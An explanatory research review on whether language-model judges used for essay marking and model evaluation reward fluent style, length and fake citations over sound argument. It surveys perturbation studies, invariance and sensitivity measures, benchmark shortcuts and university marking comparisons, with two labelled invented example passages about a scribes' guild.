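# Do AI judges reward fluent writing over sound argument?

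## What does a model judge do, and what would count as bias in one?

A model judge is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, used to score a text or choose the better of two. Educational software increasingly uses model judges to mark student essays, and AI developers use them to grade other models' answers and rank models on public leaderboards. They are cheap and fast, and they can write out reasons for a mark. The worry is that they give high scores to smooth, confident prose with plenty of references, regardless of how sound the argument is. To test this, we need some idea of what a judge does when it marks, and a definition of bias precise enough to measure.

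### From prompt to score

The user gives the model an instruction (the prompt), the text to be judged and usually a rubric, which lists the scoring criteria, often with points or weights. The model returns a number or a choice, often with a short explanation. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, adds that the user can also supply a reference text, such as a model answer. Essays on open questions rarely have one, so the judge has to rely on the rubric and what it learned in training.

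The prompt can be very short. One that Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, tried out tells the model that it is an expert essay grader and asks for a mark from 1 to 6. It does not mention argument at all. Their longer version describes each grade, with "outstanding critical thinking" at the top and "severe flaws" at the bottom. The longer prompt brought the judges' overall marks closer to human ones. When the judges had to give several separate marks, though, the short prompt usually did better, so more rubric text is no guarantee of better marking. (The judges were Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS, open-weight models well behind today's best.)

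Scoring texts separately and comparing them directly can give different results. Li and colleagues point out that a text that gets a 5 on its own can lose a direct comparison with one that gets a 4. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave judges an answer and a restyled version that followed the formatting instructions, the only stated criterion, equally well. The judges gave the two versions identical marks in 85% to 93% of cases when scoring them separately, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% when comparing them side by side. A comparison pushes the judge to find a difference, which is useful if there is a real one but harmful if the texts differ only in style.

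The other choice is between one overall mark and separate marks for each criterion. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, call these holistic and analytic rubrics, and add an "atomic" kind that breaks quality into yes-or-no questions. Brazil's national school-leaving exam, the ENEM, has an analytic rubric with five competencies worth up to 200 points each. Separate marks can show differences that are hidden in a total. In *Autorubric* (2026), for example, a judge recognised 70% of the cases of brevity but only 14% of the cases of verbosity.

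A judge that gives a separate mark for each criterion may not be judging each one separately, because its general impression of a text can affect every score. Psychologists call this the halo effect. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026), which studied the writing of language learners, reports that models asked only for an overall mark sometimes tracked the human marks for a single criterion better than models asked about that criterion. A score for "reasoning" may therefore reflect an overall impression. Asking about each criterion in a separate call is a partial remedy. This is the main method in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), and Sunkavalli's *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that it halved the halo effect.

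### Consistent marks and correct marks

Reliability is how consistently a judge gives the same score to the same text. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) tested two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, on 29 pairs of answers, repeating each comparison 50 times with the same judge. The answers in each pair were closely matched, which made the test hard. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict on that question. On about three questions in ten the verdict never changed, while on a similar number more than a fifth of the verdicts differed from the majority. A majority vote needed an average of 11 runs to have a 95% probability of matching the 50-run verdict.

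Validity is how far a score reflects the quality it is meant to measure, which measurement theorists call the construct. Here the construct is soundness of argument. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, link random error to reduced reliability and systematic error to reduced validity. Averaging many runs removes only random error. Sunkavalli had twelve judges mark 2,377 student essays several times and found that repetition made the marks steadier but not as accurate as a second trained human's. On the ENEM essays, all the judges' marks correlated about equally well with the human marks (between .47 and .56), yet the harshest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart on the 1,000-point scale. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, use the example of a thermometer stuck on one reading, which is perfectly consistent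 but useless for measuring temperature.

Most studies check a model judge against human markers. The usual statistic, according to the research synthesis *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), is quadratic weighted kappa, or QWK. It charges a penalty for every disagreement, and the penalty grows with the square of the distance. If two markers give grades *i* and *j* on a scale with *k* grades, the penalty is (*i* − *j*)² / (*k* − 1)². On a six-point scale, a miss by one grade costs 1/25 and a miss by three costs 9/25. Then:

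QWK = 1 − (total penalty observed ÷ total penalty expected by chance)

A QWK of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A judge whose penalties total 40% of the chance level gets 0.6, which is about what the best model in Kucia and colleagues' study scored for overall marks. For six separate language traits, its best score was 0.32.

QWK can be misleadingly high or low when most essays get similar marks (*LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments*, 2025). Human markers also disagree with each other. And QWK doesn't show why two markers agree. Students who reason well often write well, so a judge that responded only to the prose could still often agree with human markers.

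### Two faults

The way around this is to define bias causally. Take a text and change a surface feature, meaning a property of the wording or layout, such as length, vocabulary or formatting, that can change while the argument stays the same. If the score changes, the judge is biased with respect to that feature. Tripathi and colleagues state the condition formally. Let *y* be a text and *y_f* the same text with an irrelevant feature added, equal in quality on the criterion *p* that the judge must apply to the task *x*. The judge is at fault if its ratings differ:

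R(*y* | *x*, *p*) ≠ R(*y_f* | *x*, *p*), where *p*(*y*) = *p*(*y_f*)

In one experiment, researchers took the answer a judge had rejected and made it more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The preference flipped in about 35% of cases when the judge compared two answers, and in about 9% when it scored each alone. The judges were Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. A correlation between length and high marks would not be enough to show bias, because longer essays may contain more argument. A single changed verdict doesn't prove much either, since judges often contradict themselves when rerun on the same answers. To show bias, the edit has to change verdicts more often than a rerun does.

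This kind of test can't find a second fault, in which the argument gets worse but the score doesn't change. A judge that gave every essay 4 out of 6 would show no bias on such a test. Chen and colleagues measured both faults in seven judges, using scientific claims. The verdict stayed the same after 94.5% of harmless edits, but it changed after only 31.9% of edits that made a claim overreach its evidence, when it should have changed after all of them. Educational measurement has older terms for two closely related faults, which Xiong, Tang and colleagues (2026) apply to AI marking in *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement*. They are construct-irrelevant variance, where scores vary because of something other than what the assessment is meant to measure, and construct underrepresentation, where the assessment covers only part of what it is meant to measure.

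Whether an edit should affect the score depends on the criterion. A shift from formal to chatty language is a surface change if the criterion is whether the claims fit the evidence, but a change of substance if the criterion is tone. The size of an edit is not a reliable guide. Chen and colleagues treat removing "may" or adding "substantially" as a change to the claim itself, because the writer now asserts more. Confident wording can therefore be more than style, and a judge of soundness should mark down "certainly" where the evidence supports only "probably".

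### Logical gaps and slanted wording

We need an account of how an argument's parts fit together before we can say that it got worse. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin separated two questions a sceptic can ask about any claim. The first, "What have you got to go on?", is a request for facts, which he called data. The second, "How do you get there?", is a request for a warrant, the general claim that justifies moving from the facts to the conclusion. For example, if someone argues that Harry is a British subject because he was born in Bermuda, the warrant is that people born in Bermuda are British subjects. Some warrants support a conclusion "necessarily", while others allow exceptions and support it only "presumably".

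Writers state their reasons but mostly leave unsaid their warrants, the assumptions that connect those reasons to a claim. This is usually harmless, but Gupta, Zuckerman and O'Connor (2024) note in *Harnessing Toulmin's theory for zero-shot argument explication* that if the warrant fails, the claim no longer follows from the reason. A logical gap is a step whose conclusion does not follow from the reasons given because it needs a premise that the writer neither states nor can safely assume.

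The hard part is deciding what one can "safely assume", since every argument leaves something out. *The Problem of Missing Premises* discusses a textbook case in which Al is older than Bill and Bill is older than Charlie, so Al must be older than Charlie. One logician wanted to add a premise about how "older than" works. The essay argues that the argument is valid as it stands, and that demands for such premises never end. In a dialogue by Lewis Carroll, a Tortoise insists that Achilles write down each rule of inference as a further premise, so they never reach the conclusion. A marker who applied the Tortoise's standard would have to fail every argument. Accepting any missing premise is no better, because a reader can rescue any argument by adding "if these reasons are true, so is the conclusion".

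A workable test for marking essays is whether an informed reader who doubts the conclusion would still grant the missing premise. If so, the writer may fairly leave it out, but the gap is harmful if the premise is the point in dispute. The argument doesn't have to amount to proof. Historians' evidence, for example, almost never entails their conclusions, and it only has to support them as strongly as they are stated. Two competent markers can still disagree about whether a gap exists, because they have to interpret what the writer meant. Any test of a model judge is limited in the same way, since somebody has to decide where the gaps are.

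Subjective framing is writing that conveys the writer's attitude or takes a side without giving a reason, such as by using loaded words (calling a price rise "extortion"), using intensifiers or omitting rival views. It differs from poor argument. A good defence lawyer's closing speech takes a side from the first sentence, but may still support every step and answer the prosecution's best point. An essay with an even tone can still be badly argued if it concludes that one thing caused another merely because it came first. The two overlap when a conclusion depends on excluding other explanations, because leaving them out both slants the essay and weakens its argument.

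### Two accounts of a guild

The two passages below are invented, and so are the towns, the figures and every work they cite. Each explains the decline of a town's guild of scribes, who copied books and documents by hand.

**Version A (invented)**

> When the first press creaked into motion on Harnwick's Tanner Street in 1481, it sounded the death knell of a craft three centuries old. Marrable, in his magisterial *The Quill and the Forme*, counts forty-one master scribes on the guild rolls in the year before the press arrived. By 1501, as Oestrick demonstrates in *Ledgers of a Dying Craft*, only nine remained. Tellier's *Ink and Dominion* rightly names these years "the great silence of the pens". The sequence admits of no doubt. First came the press; then came the ruin. It was unquestionably the machine that emptied the scribes' benches and extinguished their art.

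**Version B (invented)**

Harnwick's guild had 41 master scribes in 1480 and 9 in 1501. A press opened in the town in 1481, but the guild might have shrunk anyway. Costerby, a day's walk away, had a guild of about the same size, with similar customers, and no press until 1510. Its guild went from 38 masters to 35 over the same years. Plague could also have caused Harnwick's decline, since it killed many people there in 1489, but it killed about as many in Costerby. So the press probably caused much of the decline in Harnwick, though this is only one comparison and some of the Costerby rolls are missing.

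Both versions use the same headcounts and blame the press for the guild's decline. Version A's data show that the guild shrank after the press arrived. To conclude that the press was the cause, it needs a warrant such as "nothing else in those years could have emptied the guild", which a sceptical historian would dispute. Two of its citations support the headcounts and the third is the source of a phrase, but none is relevant to the warrant. Deleting "unquestionably" would make the passage less overconfident but leave the warrant unsupported. Adding the figures from Costerby would do much to support it, even if every flourish stayed in.

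## How can we test whether a judge follows the argument or its surface?

Researchers first tested judges by changing one feature of a text and checking whether the verdict changed. In *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024), Guiming Hardy Chen and colleagues showed that made-up citations could mislead judges. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, drew on that work to build CALM, a set of automated tests for twelve possible biases, including a preference for long answers, trust in fake authorities, a reaction to emotional tone and a failure to notice bad logic.

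### Changing one feature at a time

CALM mostly uses pairs of answers. The judge picks the better one, a language model edits one of the two, and the judge picks again. The robustness rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict stays the same. Ye and colleagues also asked for a second verdict on each unedited pair, to see how often the judge changed its choice anyway. Their six judges included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, which are now old models.

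For the length test, GPT-4-Turbo padded the worse of two answers to a maths or science question. Padding changed only a few verdicts. Depending on the judge, 88% to 98% stayed the same, compared with 97% to almost 100% on a rerun without padding. The authority test used more closely matched answers, and judges changed 8% to 14% of their verdicts even without an edit. When invented books, web addresses and quotations were added, they changed about 14% to 34%. These fake citations made hardly any difference to GPT-4-Turbo, which changed 15% of its verdicts with them and 14% without, but ChatGPT's rate rose from 9% to 34%.

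A change in surface style can also make judges less likely to favor a text. When GPT-4-Turbo rewrote the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, the judges changed 20% to 35% of their verdicts, because they tended to prefer unemotional writing.

The test for bad logic works differently because the verdict should change. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4-Turbo rewrite the better answer to make its logic "completely chaotic". In their preprint, they counted the judge as right if it then switched to the other answer. The published robustness rates run from 0.917 to 0.985, but it isn't clear what they measure. The formula counts verdicts that stay the same, which would mean that the judges missed almost every chaotic argument. The rates more likely count switches, since the paper treats higher figures as better, and that would mean the judges caught almost all of them.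 Even so, a completely chaotic argument is much easier to spot than an orderly one with a missing step.

An edit can also change more than the researchers intend. Padding may blur a point or add a new one, in which case the judge isn't wrong to change its verdict. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), which tests for seven biases by the same method, uses human raters to check for this. Six graduate students compared 500 original answers with their longer or more emotional versions and rated whether the edits had preserved the facts, the reasoning and the main points.

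Checks like these can't catch a judge that never changes its verdict, which would still get a perfect score.

### Measuring both kinds of mistake

A complete test needs harmful edits as well as harmless ones. Chen and colleagues define a rate for each. Let J(*x*) be the judge's verdict on a text *x*, and let T(*x*) be the same text after an edit. Then:

S = Pr[ J(T(*x*)) = J(*x*) ], for edits that should not affect the verdict

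R = Pr[ J(T(*x*)) ≠ J(*x*) ], for edits that should change the verdict

They call S invariance and R construct sensitivity. Neither rate determines the other. A judge that gives every essay 4 out of 6 has a perfect S of 1 and an R of 0. A judge that changes its mark after every edit, even a moved comma, has an S of 0 and a perfect R of 1. A judge that changes 30% of its marks at random has an S of 0.70 and an R of 0.30. None of these judges evaluates the argument, and for all three S and R add up to 1. We should therefore compare R with 1 − S, the rate at which harmless edits change the verdict.

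Suppose a history teacher tests a judge on essays about the guild at Harnwick. She makes 20 harmless edits, such as reordering clauses, and 20 harmful ones, such as deleting the comparison with a town that had no press. The verdict stays the same after 19 of the harmless edits, so S = 19/20 = 0.95. It changes after 6 of the harmful ones, so R = 6/20 = 0.30. A judge that reacted to edits at random, with the same S, would have changed its verdict after about one of the 20 harmful edits. This judge is therefore picking up something real, but it still missed 14 weakened arguments. (With so few edits the estimate is rough, and the true R could be anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.5.)

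The two rates should be kept separate because different judges can have the same average. The average here is 0.625, which is also the average for a judge with an S of 0.70 and an R of 0.55, even though that judge would change almost a third of its marks for no good reason. The teacher should also check the direction of each change, because R currently goes up even if the judge gives the weakened essay a higher mark.

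Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues had already run a test of this kind in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (2024), though Chen and colleagues present the pairing of S and R as new for judges of text. The earlier test used 2,400 edited answers, 516 of which deserved the same score as the original. The harmful edits to long-form answers ranged from spelling mistakes to scrambled chronology and lost coherence. With a rubric, GPT-4-Turbo left its score unchanged after 96% of the harmless edits and 85% of these harmful ones, giving an S of 0.96 and an R of 0.15. Without the rubric, S fell to 0.71 and R rose to 0.43.

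The rubric mainly made the judge more reluctant to change its score after either kind of edit. It didn't clearly make the judge better or worse at telling the two kinds apart. Harmful edits changed the score 11 percentage points more often than harmless ones with the rubric, and 14 points more often without it. This reluctance may be partly due to the rubric's three-point scale, which leaves little room to deduct for a small fault, though Doddapaneni and colleagues found that a five-point scale helped only slightly. Sometimes the judge described the error in its written explanation and still gave the same score. It did much better on errors in calculations and formulas, missing only a third of them even with the rubric.

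A judge that marks harshly can seem good at spotting errors in a test like this. When Llama 3 70B had a reference answer to compare with, it gave full marks to only 3% of the damaged long-form answers, but also to only 13% of the harmless rewordings.

Chen and colleagues asked each judge for a grade and set the cut-off between verdicts themselves, so that they could compare the judges fairly. Moving the cut-off raises one rate at the expense of the other, just as a more sensitive smoke alarm catches more fires but gives more false alarms. They compared the judges at settings where S was at least 0.90.

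### How seven judges did

The judge in this experiment read single scientific claims and decided whether each went beyond its evidence. One family of models wrote the edits, a second checked them and a third judged the claims. Three people decided which edits made a claim go beyond its evidence. In an earlier version, the checking model's verdict also counted, and it rejected all 12 edits that made a claim stronger. Each time it identified the change in wording but rated it as unimportant. That filter would have limited the test to changes in strength that a model could already detect.

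The three annotators labelled 478 pairs of sentences, and any two agreed about 85% of the time. They confirmed 246 of the 288 edits meant to be harmful. The final test used those 246 edits and 96 harmless ones.

| Judge | S | R | R for wider claims | R for stronger claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.500 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.474 | 0.423 |
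| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.474 | 0.349 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.223 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.140 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.239 | 0.107 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.092 |
| Mean | 0.945 | 0.319 | 0.383 | 0.262 |

Harmful edits changed the verdict far more often than harmless ones did, so the judges detected some overclaiming, but they missed it about two-thirds of the time. Even the best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, missed 44% of the harmful edits. The judges differ widely, but S does not reflect this. Llama 4 Scout ties for the highest S but has the lowest R.

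The last two columns show two kinds of overclaiming. A scope edit makes a claim cover more cases, while a strength edit makes it sound more certain about the same cases. For example, if a conclusion says the press "probably caused much of the decline in Harnwick", replacing "in Harnwick" with "in every town in the region" widens its scope, and deleting "probably" increases its strength. Chen and colleagues found that the judges caught 38.3% of scope edits and 26.2% of strength edits. All seven judges caught a larger share of scope edits, though for Llama 4 Scout the difference was close to zero.

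The strength edits were no smaller than the scope edits, so edit size does not explain the gap. Scope edits tended to lengthen the sentence and strength edits to shorten it, but the gap remained when the researchers looked at lengthened and shortened sentences separately.

Judges reacted most often to a stronger quantifier, such as "all" in place of "some", and to a claim extended to a neighbouring field (44.5% each). They reacted least often to the removal of a hedge such as "may" (21.0%). Chen and colleagues had expected this, because a deleted hedge leaves a fluent sentence with nothing to show that a word is missing. That can't be the whole explanation, because judges reacted to only 23.5% of added intensifiers such as "substantially", which are visible in the text. They did better, at 37.9%, when an edit deleted the conditions under which a result held. The researchers also report that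 a different grouping of the edits, which they thought of only after seeing the results, fits the pattern slightly better. The low figures for hedges and intensifiers are better supported than the theory about scope and strength.

If essays behaved like single claims, a student who deleted a necessary "probably" would usually get the same mark. But there are several reasons not to apply these numbers directly to essays. Most of the seven judges are small or cheap models, and the strongest current ones may do much better. A judge also has an easier job with one sentence and its evidence than with an essay, where the relevant evidence may be three pages away. And overclaiming is only one way for an argument to fail. A conclusion can be suitably cautious and still depend on a premise that nobody has defended, and this experiment included no such cases. (Experiments that delete a step from a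 proof come closer.)

The high S is limited too, because it doesn't cover edits that add length. The researchers planned two kinds of harmless edit that made sentences longer, but dropped them because the annotators couldn't agree that they were harmless. Some of the padding, such as "as is well known", asserted something new. One annotator also thought that describing a thing more precisely changes the claim made about it. The remaining edits changed only formatting, formality or word order.

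Chen and colleagues did not carry out some planned parts of their study. They predict that a majority vote over several runs or judges would raise S without raising R, but they didn't test this. They also state in the abstract that telling a model to be accurate has opposite effects on scope and strength, but they write in the main text that they did not measure those effects.

### Longer texts

Two studies from August 2026 suggest that the problem extends beyond single sentences. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) had two open-weight models review 165 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, after planting 145 errors in 55 of them. The errors included reversed conclusions and claims that went beyond the results. The models' reviews identified 12.1% of the errors, and 22.2% when the prompt told the models to cross-check the paper's claims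 against its results and figures. This test is stricter than checking whether a score changes, because the reviewer had to identify what was wrong and where.

The same study shows how a judge can pass a bias test for the wrong reason. Putting a famous or an obscure university on a paper made almost no difference to the models' scores, but neither did the quality of the paper. Human reviewers gave an average of 3.4 out of 10 to clear rejections, 5.4 to borderline papers and 6.8 to clear acceptances. The models, reading the text without the figures, gave all three groups between 7.0 and 7.2, which is very close to what the judge that gives every essay the same mark would do. The models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, are well behind today's best, so newer models may do better.

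*Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 600 research ideas, each in 15 versions. Some versions kept the idea but made the writing wordier, grander or more confident. Others removed supporting detail, introduced a logical flaw or added substance. The judges gave the stronger version a higher score in only 50.4% of comparisons, so about half the time a better idea gained nothing. This isn't quite the same as guessing, because a tie counts as a failure. When a good idea in plain prose competed with a weak one presented persuasively, the good idea won 55.4% of the time.

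Ji and colleagues then trained a separate model to describe the style of each text and warn the judge not to reward it. With this help, the judge scored the better version higher 75.9% of the time, up from 50.4%, and scored plainly written good ideas above well-packaged weak ones 89.9% of the time. The average effect of style on the scores fell much less, from 0.566 to 0.501. So most of the improvement came from the judge getting better at telling strong ideas from weak ones, which a test of style bias alone would have missed. The ranking of the versions depends on how well a language model followed instructions to improve or damage the ideas, so some supposedly worse versions may not have been worse.

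### Why agreement with a benchmark can mislead

Developers often defend a judge by showing that it agrees with a benchmark, a set of answers already labelled with the right verdicts. Like agreement with human markers, this is weak evidence if the judge could reach the same verdicts from surface features alone, for example by picking the longer answer.

Chen and colleagues measured how well such shortcuts work by training simple programs to predict which of two answers a benchmark marks as better. The programs used only length, counts of things like punctuation and digits, and short sequences of characters. On four public benchmarks they were right between 55% and 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The highest figure, 67.4%, was for MT-Bench, where the verdicts are human votes. A judge that agreed with 70% of those votes would therefore be only slightly more accurate than a program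 that can't follow an argument.

Trying to remove one shortcut from a test can create another. RewardBench, a benchmark for models that score answers, was designed to keep length from giving away the right answer. But a judge that always chose the shorter answer would be right in 59.7% of its pairs.

These results don't prove that judges take the shortcuts. The programs were trained on other items from the same benchmark, which a judge usually isn't, and short sequences of characters carry a little content as well as style. In the two cases where the researchers could test a program on a different benchmark, it did much worse, so most of the clues seem to be specific to each benchmark. MT-Bench's high figure could mean that its voters simply liked longer answers, or that the longer answers were often better. In either case, high agreement with the votes doesn't show whether the judge followed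 the reasoning.

The programs did worst on RM-Bench, with 54.7%, which makes it the best of the four benchmarks by this measure. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) used the same model, GPT-4o, to write most of its right and wrong answers, so the wrong ones don't read like the work of a weaker writer. Some wrong answers differ from the right one by a single word. In one example, the right answer says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition and the wrong one says entanglement. A reward model, which scores answers to guide the training of other models, gave the right answer 4.48, the wrong one 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong one 4.66.

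Each answer also comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with headings and other formatting. Comparing every right version with every wrong version makes nine pairs. A judge that always picks the more elaborate style would be right on the three pairs where the right answer is more elaborate, wrong on the three where the wrong answer is, and forced to guess on the three where the styles match. Its expected score is 50%, the same as random guessing.

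Splitting the results this way also shows where a reward model goes wrong. Liu and colleagues report that one of the best reward models of 2024 was right 70.1% of the time overall, but only 46.6% of the time when the wrong answer had the more attractive style. However, the wrong answers mostly contain errors of fact, maths or code, and the benchmark doesn't test whether a judge notices a missing premise in an essay.

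The same design would work for essays. Version A of the account of Harnwick's guild is ornate and badly supported, while Version B is plain and better argued. A judge that prefers Version B may be following the argument, or it may just favor plain prose. To find out which, a tester could add an ornate version that includes the comparison with Costerby and a plain one that leaves it out. A judge that follows the argument should rank both accounts with the comparison above both accounts without it. The new ornate version would have to omit "unquestionably", because that word makes the claim stronger as well as the style grander.

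## Do judges give higher marks to long, polished essays?

Essay-marking software predates language models by decades. In 1966 its pioneer, Ellis Page, distinguished the qualities that markers care about, such as apt word choice, from things a computer could count in their place, such as uncommon words. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, argues that the software still relied on such counts half a century later. His main example is e-rater, which the testing company ETS used alongside human markers on the GRE, an exam for applicants to graduate school. E-rater scored vocabulary by the length and rarity of the words, and organisation by the number and length of the paragraphs. ETS weighted these measures so that the total would match human readers' marks as closely as possible.

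In 2014 Perelman, who taught writing at MIT, and three students built a program that turns a few keywords into pages of serious-sounding nonsense. One essay that got full marks included the words "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration". Perelman submitted 38 of these essays to a practice site for the GRE, and e-rater gave 16 of them the top mark of 6. Fourteen of those were 950 to 999 words long, a length he reached by shuffling together the paragraphs of two nonsense essays.

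Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) gave ETS's response in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*. They generated 106,239 nonsense essays and found that the 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5. They then built a detector that caught every nonsense essay in their test and flagged fewer than 100 of 434,656 real ones. Perelman replied that no student could take his generator into an exam, but that students could still pad their essays and memorise long words. Adding a few long words may not help much. Cahill and colleagues cite an experiment that replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer ones and left 80% to 90% of e-rater's marks unchanged.

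A language model responds to what the words mean, so it would probably reject Perelman's essays. It could still give extra credit for length and rare words in an essay that makes sense.

### Psychology essays at three universities

OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, a report that a Cambridge-led team published in May 2026, compares AI marks with the official marks on 761 undergraduate psychology essays. The essays came from 125 volunteers at three British universities and covered 87 assignments. The judges were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The team tried 27 prompts on each model, some with a full rubric and some with none, and kept the one that worked best on a fifth of the essays. It then combined the three models' marks, giving more weight to the more accurate models. These figures therefore show the models at close to their best:

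| University | Essays | Same degree band | Average difference (out of 100) | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 |

The five degree bands run from First to Fail. The QWK for Cambridge is close to what the team would expect between two human markers, but the other two QWKs are lower.

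In *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, the University of Cambridge's article about the study, the researchers suggest that the differences come from the spread of grades. The Cambridge essays, all from supervised exams, had the narrowest spread, and the Manchester Metropolitan essays, all coursework, had the widest. A narrow spread makes it easier to hit the right band, but it usually lowers correlations. Cambridge had the highest correlation between AI and human marks as well as the most matching bands, so the type of essay or the style of marking may matter too. The three universities differed in all these ways at once, so the data can't separate the causes.

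The models agreed with each other much more than with the human markers. QWK was above 0.74 for every pair of models. All three models chose the same band for only 56% of the essays, but almost all the disagreements were between neighbouring bands. The models were also very consistent when the team resubmitted 100 essays over five days. Gemini gave the same mark 99% of the time, Claude 98% and GPT-5.4 84%.

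All three models gave marks that were too close to the middle. On average, each gave several points less than the human mark to an essay with a 75, which is a clear First, and several points more to an essay with a 50. Some of this gap would appear even with a perfect judge, because an essay with a very high human mark has often had a generous marker. But that is unlikely to explain the whole effect. The spread of Gemini's marks at Cambridge was only 47% of the spread of the human marks, and even the widest, Claude's at Nottingham, was 82%. Some prompts described the usual distribution of marks and told the model to correct for cautious marking, but the problem remained even with the best prompts.

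The team also measured four groups of linguistic features: range of vocabulary, sentence complexity, length, and links between ideas, such as connectives and names that recur from one sentence to the next. Essays that scored higher on any of the four tended to get higher AI marks, but the effects were small. Vocabulary range was the best predictor of the combined AI mark, with a small-to-medium effect that came more from Gemini's and Claude's marks than from GPT-5.4's. The same features were almost unrelated to the human marks.

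### What the correlations leave open

The team concluded that the models are "oversensitive to linguistic features". But these are only correlations, and a better argument can bring in the same features. In the invented essay on Harnwick's guild of scribes, adding the comparison with Costerby, the town without a press, makes the essay longer, introduces new vocabulary and probably requires another "but" or "so". A judge that gave extra marks only for the better argument would seem to be rewarding all three features.

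The human marks make this innocent explanation less likely, because features that went along with good arguments should have predicted those marks as well. The explanation could still be right. A single human mark is probably noisier than the average of three models' marks, which would weaken any correlation, and the models may have rewarded real merits that the human markers gave little credit for. To test this, researchers could change an essay's style, keep its content and have it marked again.

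### Same content, different style

For *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (March 2026), Jadhav, Danve and Shaw wrote answers to 60 questions, 20 each in maths, programming and essay writing. They then rewrote each answer in three versions, one with grammar and spelling mistakes, one in casual slang, and one in phrasing typical of non-native speakers. In the prompt, they told the judges to mark only the content and not to deduct anything for grammar, style or informal language.

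Both judges took marks off the essays anyway. These are the average losses on a 10-point scale:

| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar and spelling mistakes | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The maths and programming answers lost few or no marks. Jadhav and colleagues point out that a judge can verify that *x* = 4 however casually the student puts it. An essay has no such answer to check, so style may affect its mark more.

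This is better evidence of cause than a correlation, but it comes from two older open-weight models and only 20 essay questions. The researchers also judged the quality of the answers themselves instead of using independent markers, and slang can make a claim vaguer as well as more casual. The original answers were in standard academic English and the edits all made them rougher, so the experiment shows that these judges penalised unpolished prose, but it doesn't show that grander prose would have raised the mark of an already competent essay.

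A marking system built to ignore style can do much better. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested one that marks short answers about difficult situations, such as a quarrel between two students leading a group project. The test measures skills like teamwork, so spelling and sentence structure shouldn't count. Language models from the GPT-5 series check each answer for specific elements, such as a way to resolve the quarrel, and a separate statistical formula turns the results into a mark from 1 to 5.

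Walsh and Ivan altered 545 answers and had the system mark them again. The original answers averaged 54 words and 3.11 points. Pasting in a second copy of the answer lowered the average score to 2.82. In an earlier study of an older kind of scoring system, the same change had added almost a full point on a six-point scale. Restating the scenario made the answers 77% longer but left the average almost unchanged at 3.12. Adding a stock sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental raised the average slightly, to 3.28, though that sentence does describe relevant behaviour.

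Random spelling errors made little difference until they affected about 35% of the characters, by which point the text is hard for a person to read. Vocabulary and sentence structure mattered a little more. The average mark rose from 2.89 for the simplest versions, written at about an eight-year-old's reading level, to 3.22 for the most complex. The simplest versions were about 13% shorter than the most complex ones, so they may have lost some content.

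Both researchers work for the company that runs this test, and a 54-word answer is much shorter than an essay. Still, their system was far less sensitive to errors than Jadhav and colleagues' judges, though neither was supposed to take errors into account. It used newer models, which checked for specific content instead of giving an overall mark. Either difference could explain the result.

### Evidence against a preference for length

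*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, June 2026) found almost no preference for long answers in the 21 judges it tested, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, two of the three models in the OpRaise study. Each judge compared pairs of chatbot answers from the benchmark MT-Bench, and the researchers measured the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict. The highest correlation was 0.0103 and most were below 0.005, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

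This is also a correlation, so it needs the same caution as OpRaise's. If the longer answers happened to be slightly worse, a judge that liked length could still show a correlation near zero. The figures are also lower than one would expect. Simple programs predicted 67% of the human votes on MT-Bench from surface features that included length (see the previous section), and the 21 judges agreed with 79% to 85% of those votes, excluding ties. If the voters' choices followed length at all, the judges' choices should have followed it to some extent. Norman and colleagues warn that they used only one set of instructions and one measure of the bias, and that the result may not hold for other tasks.

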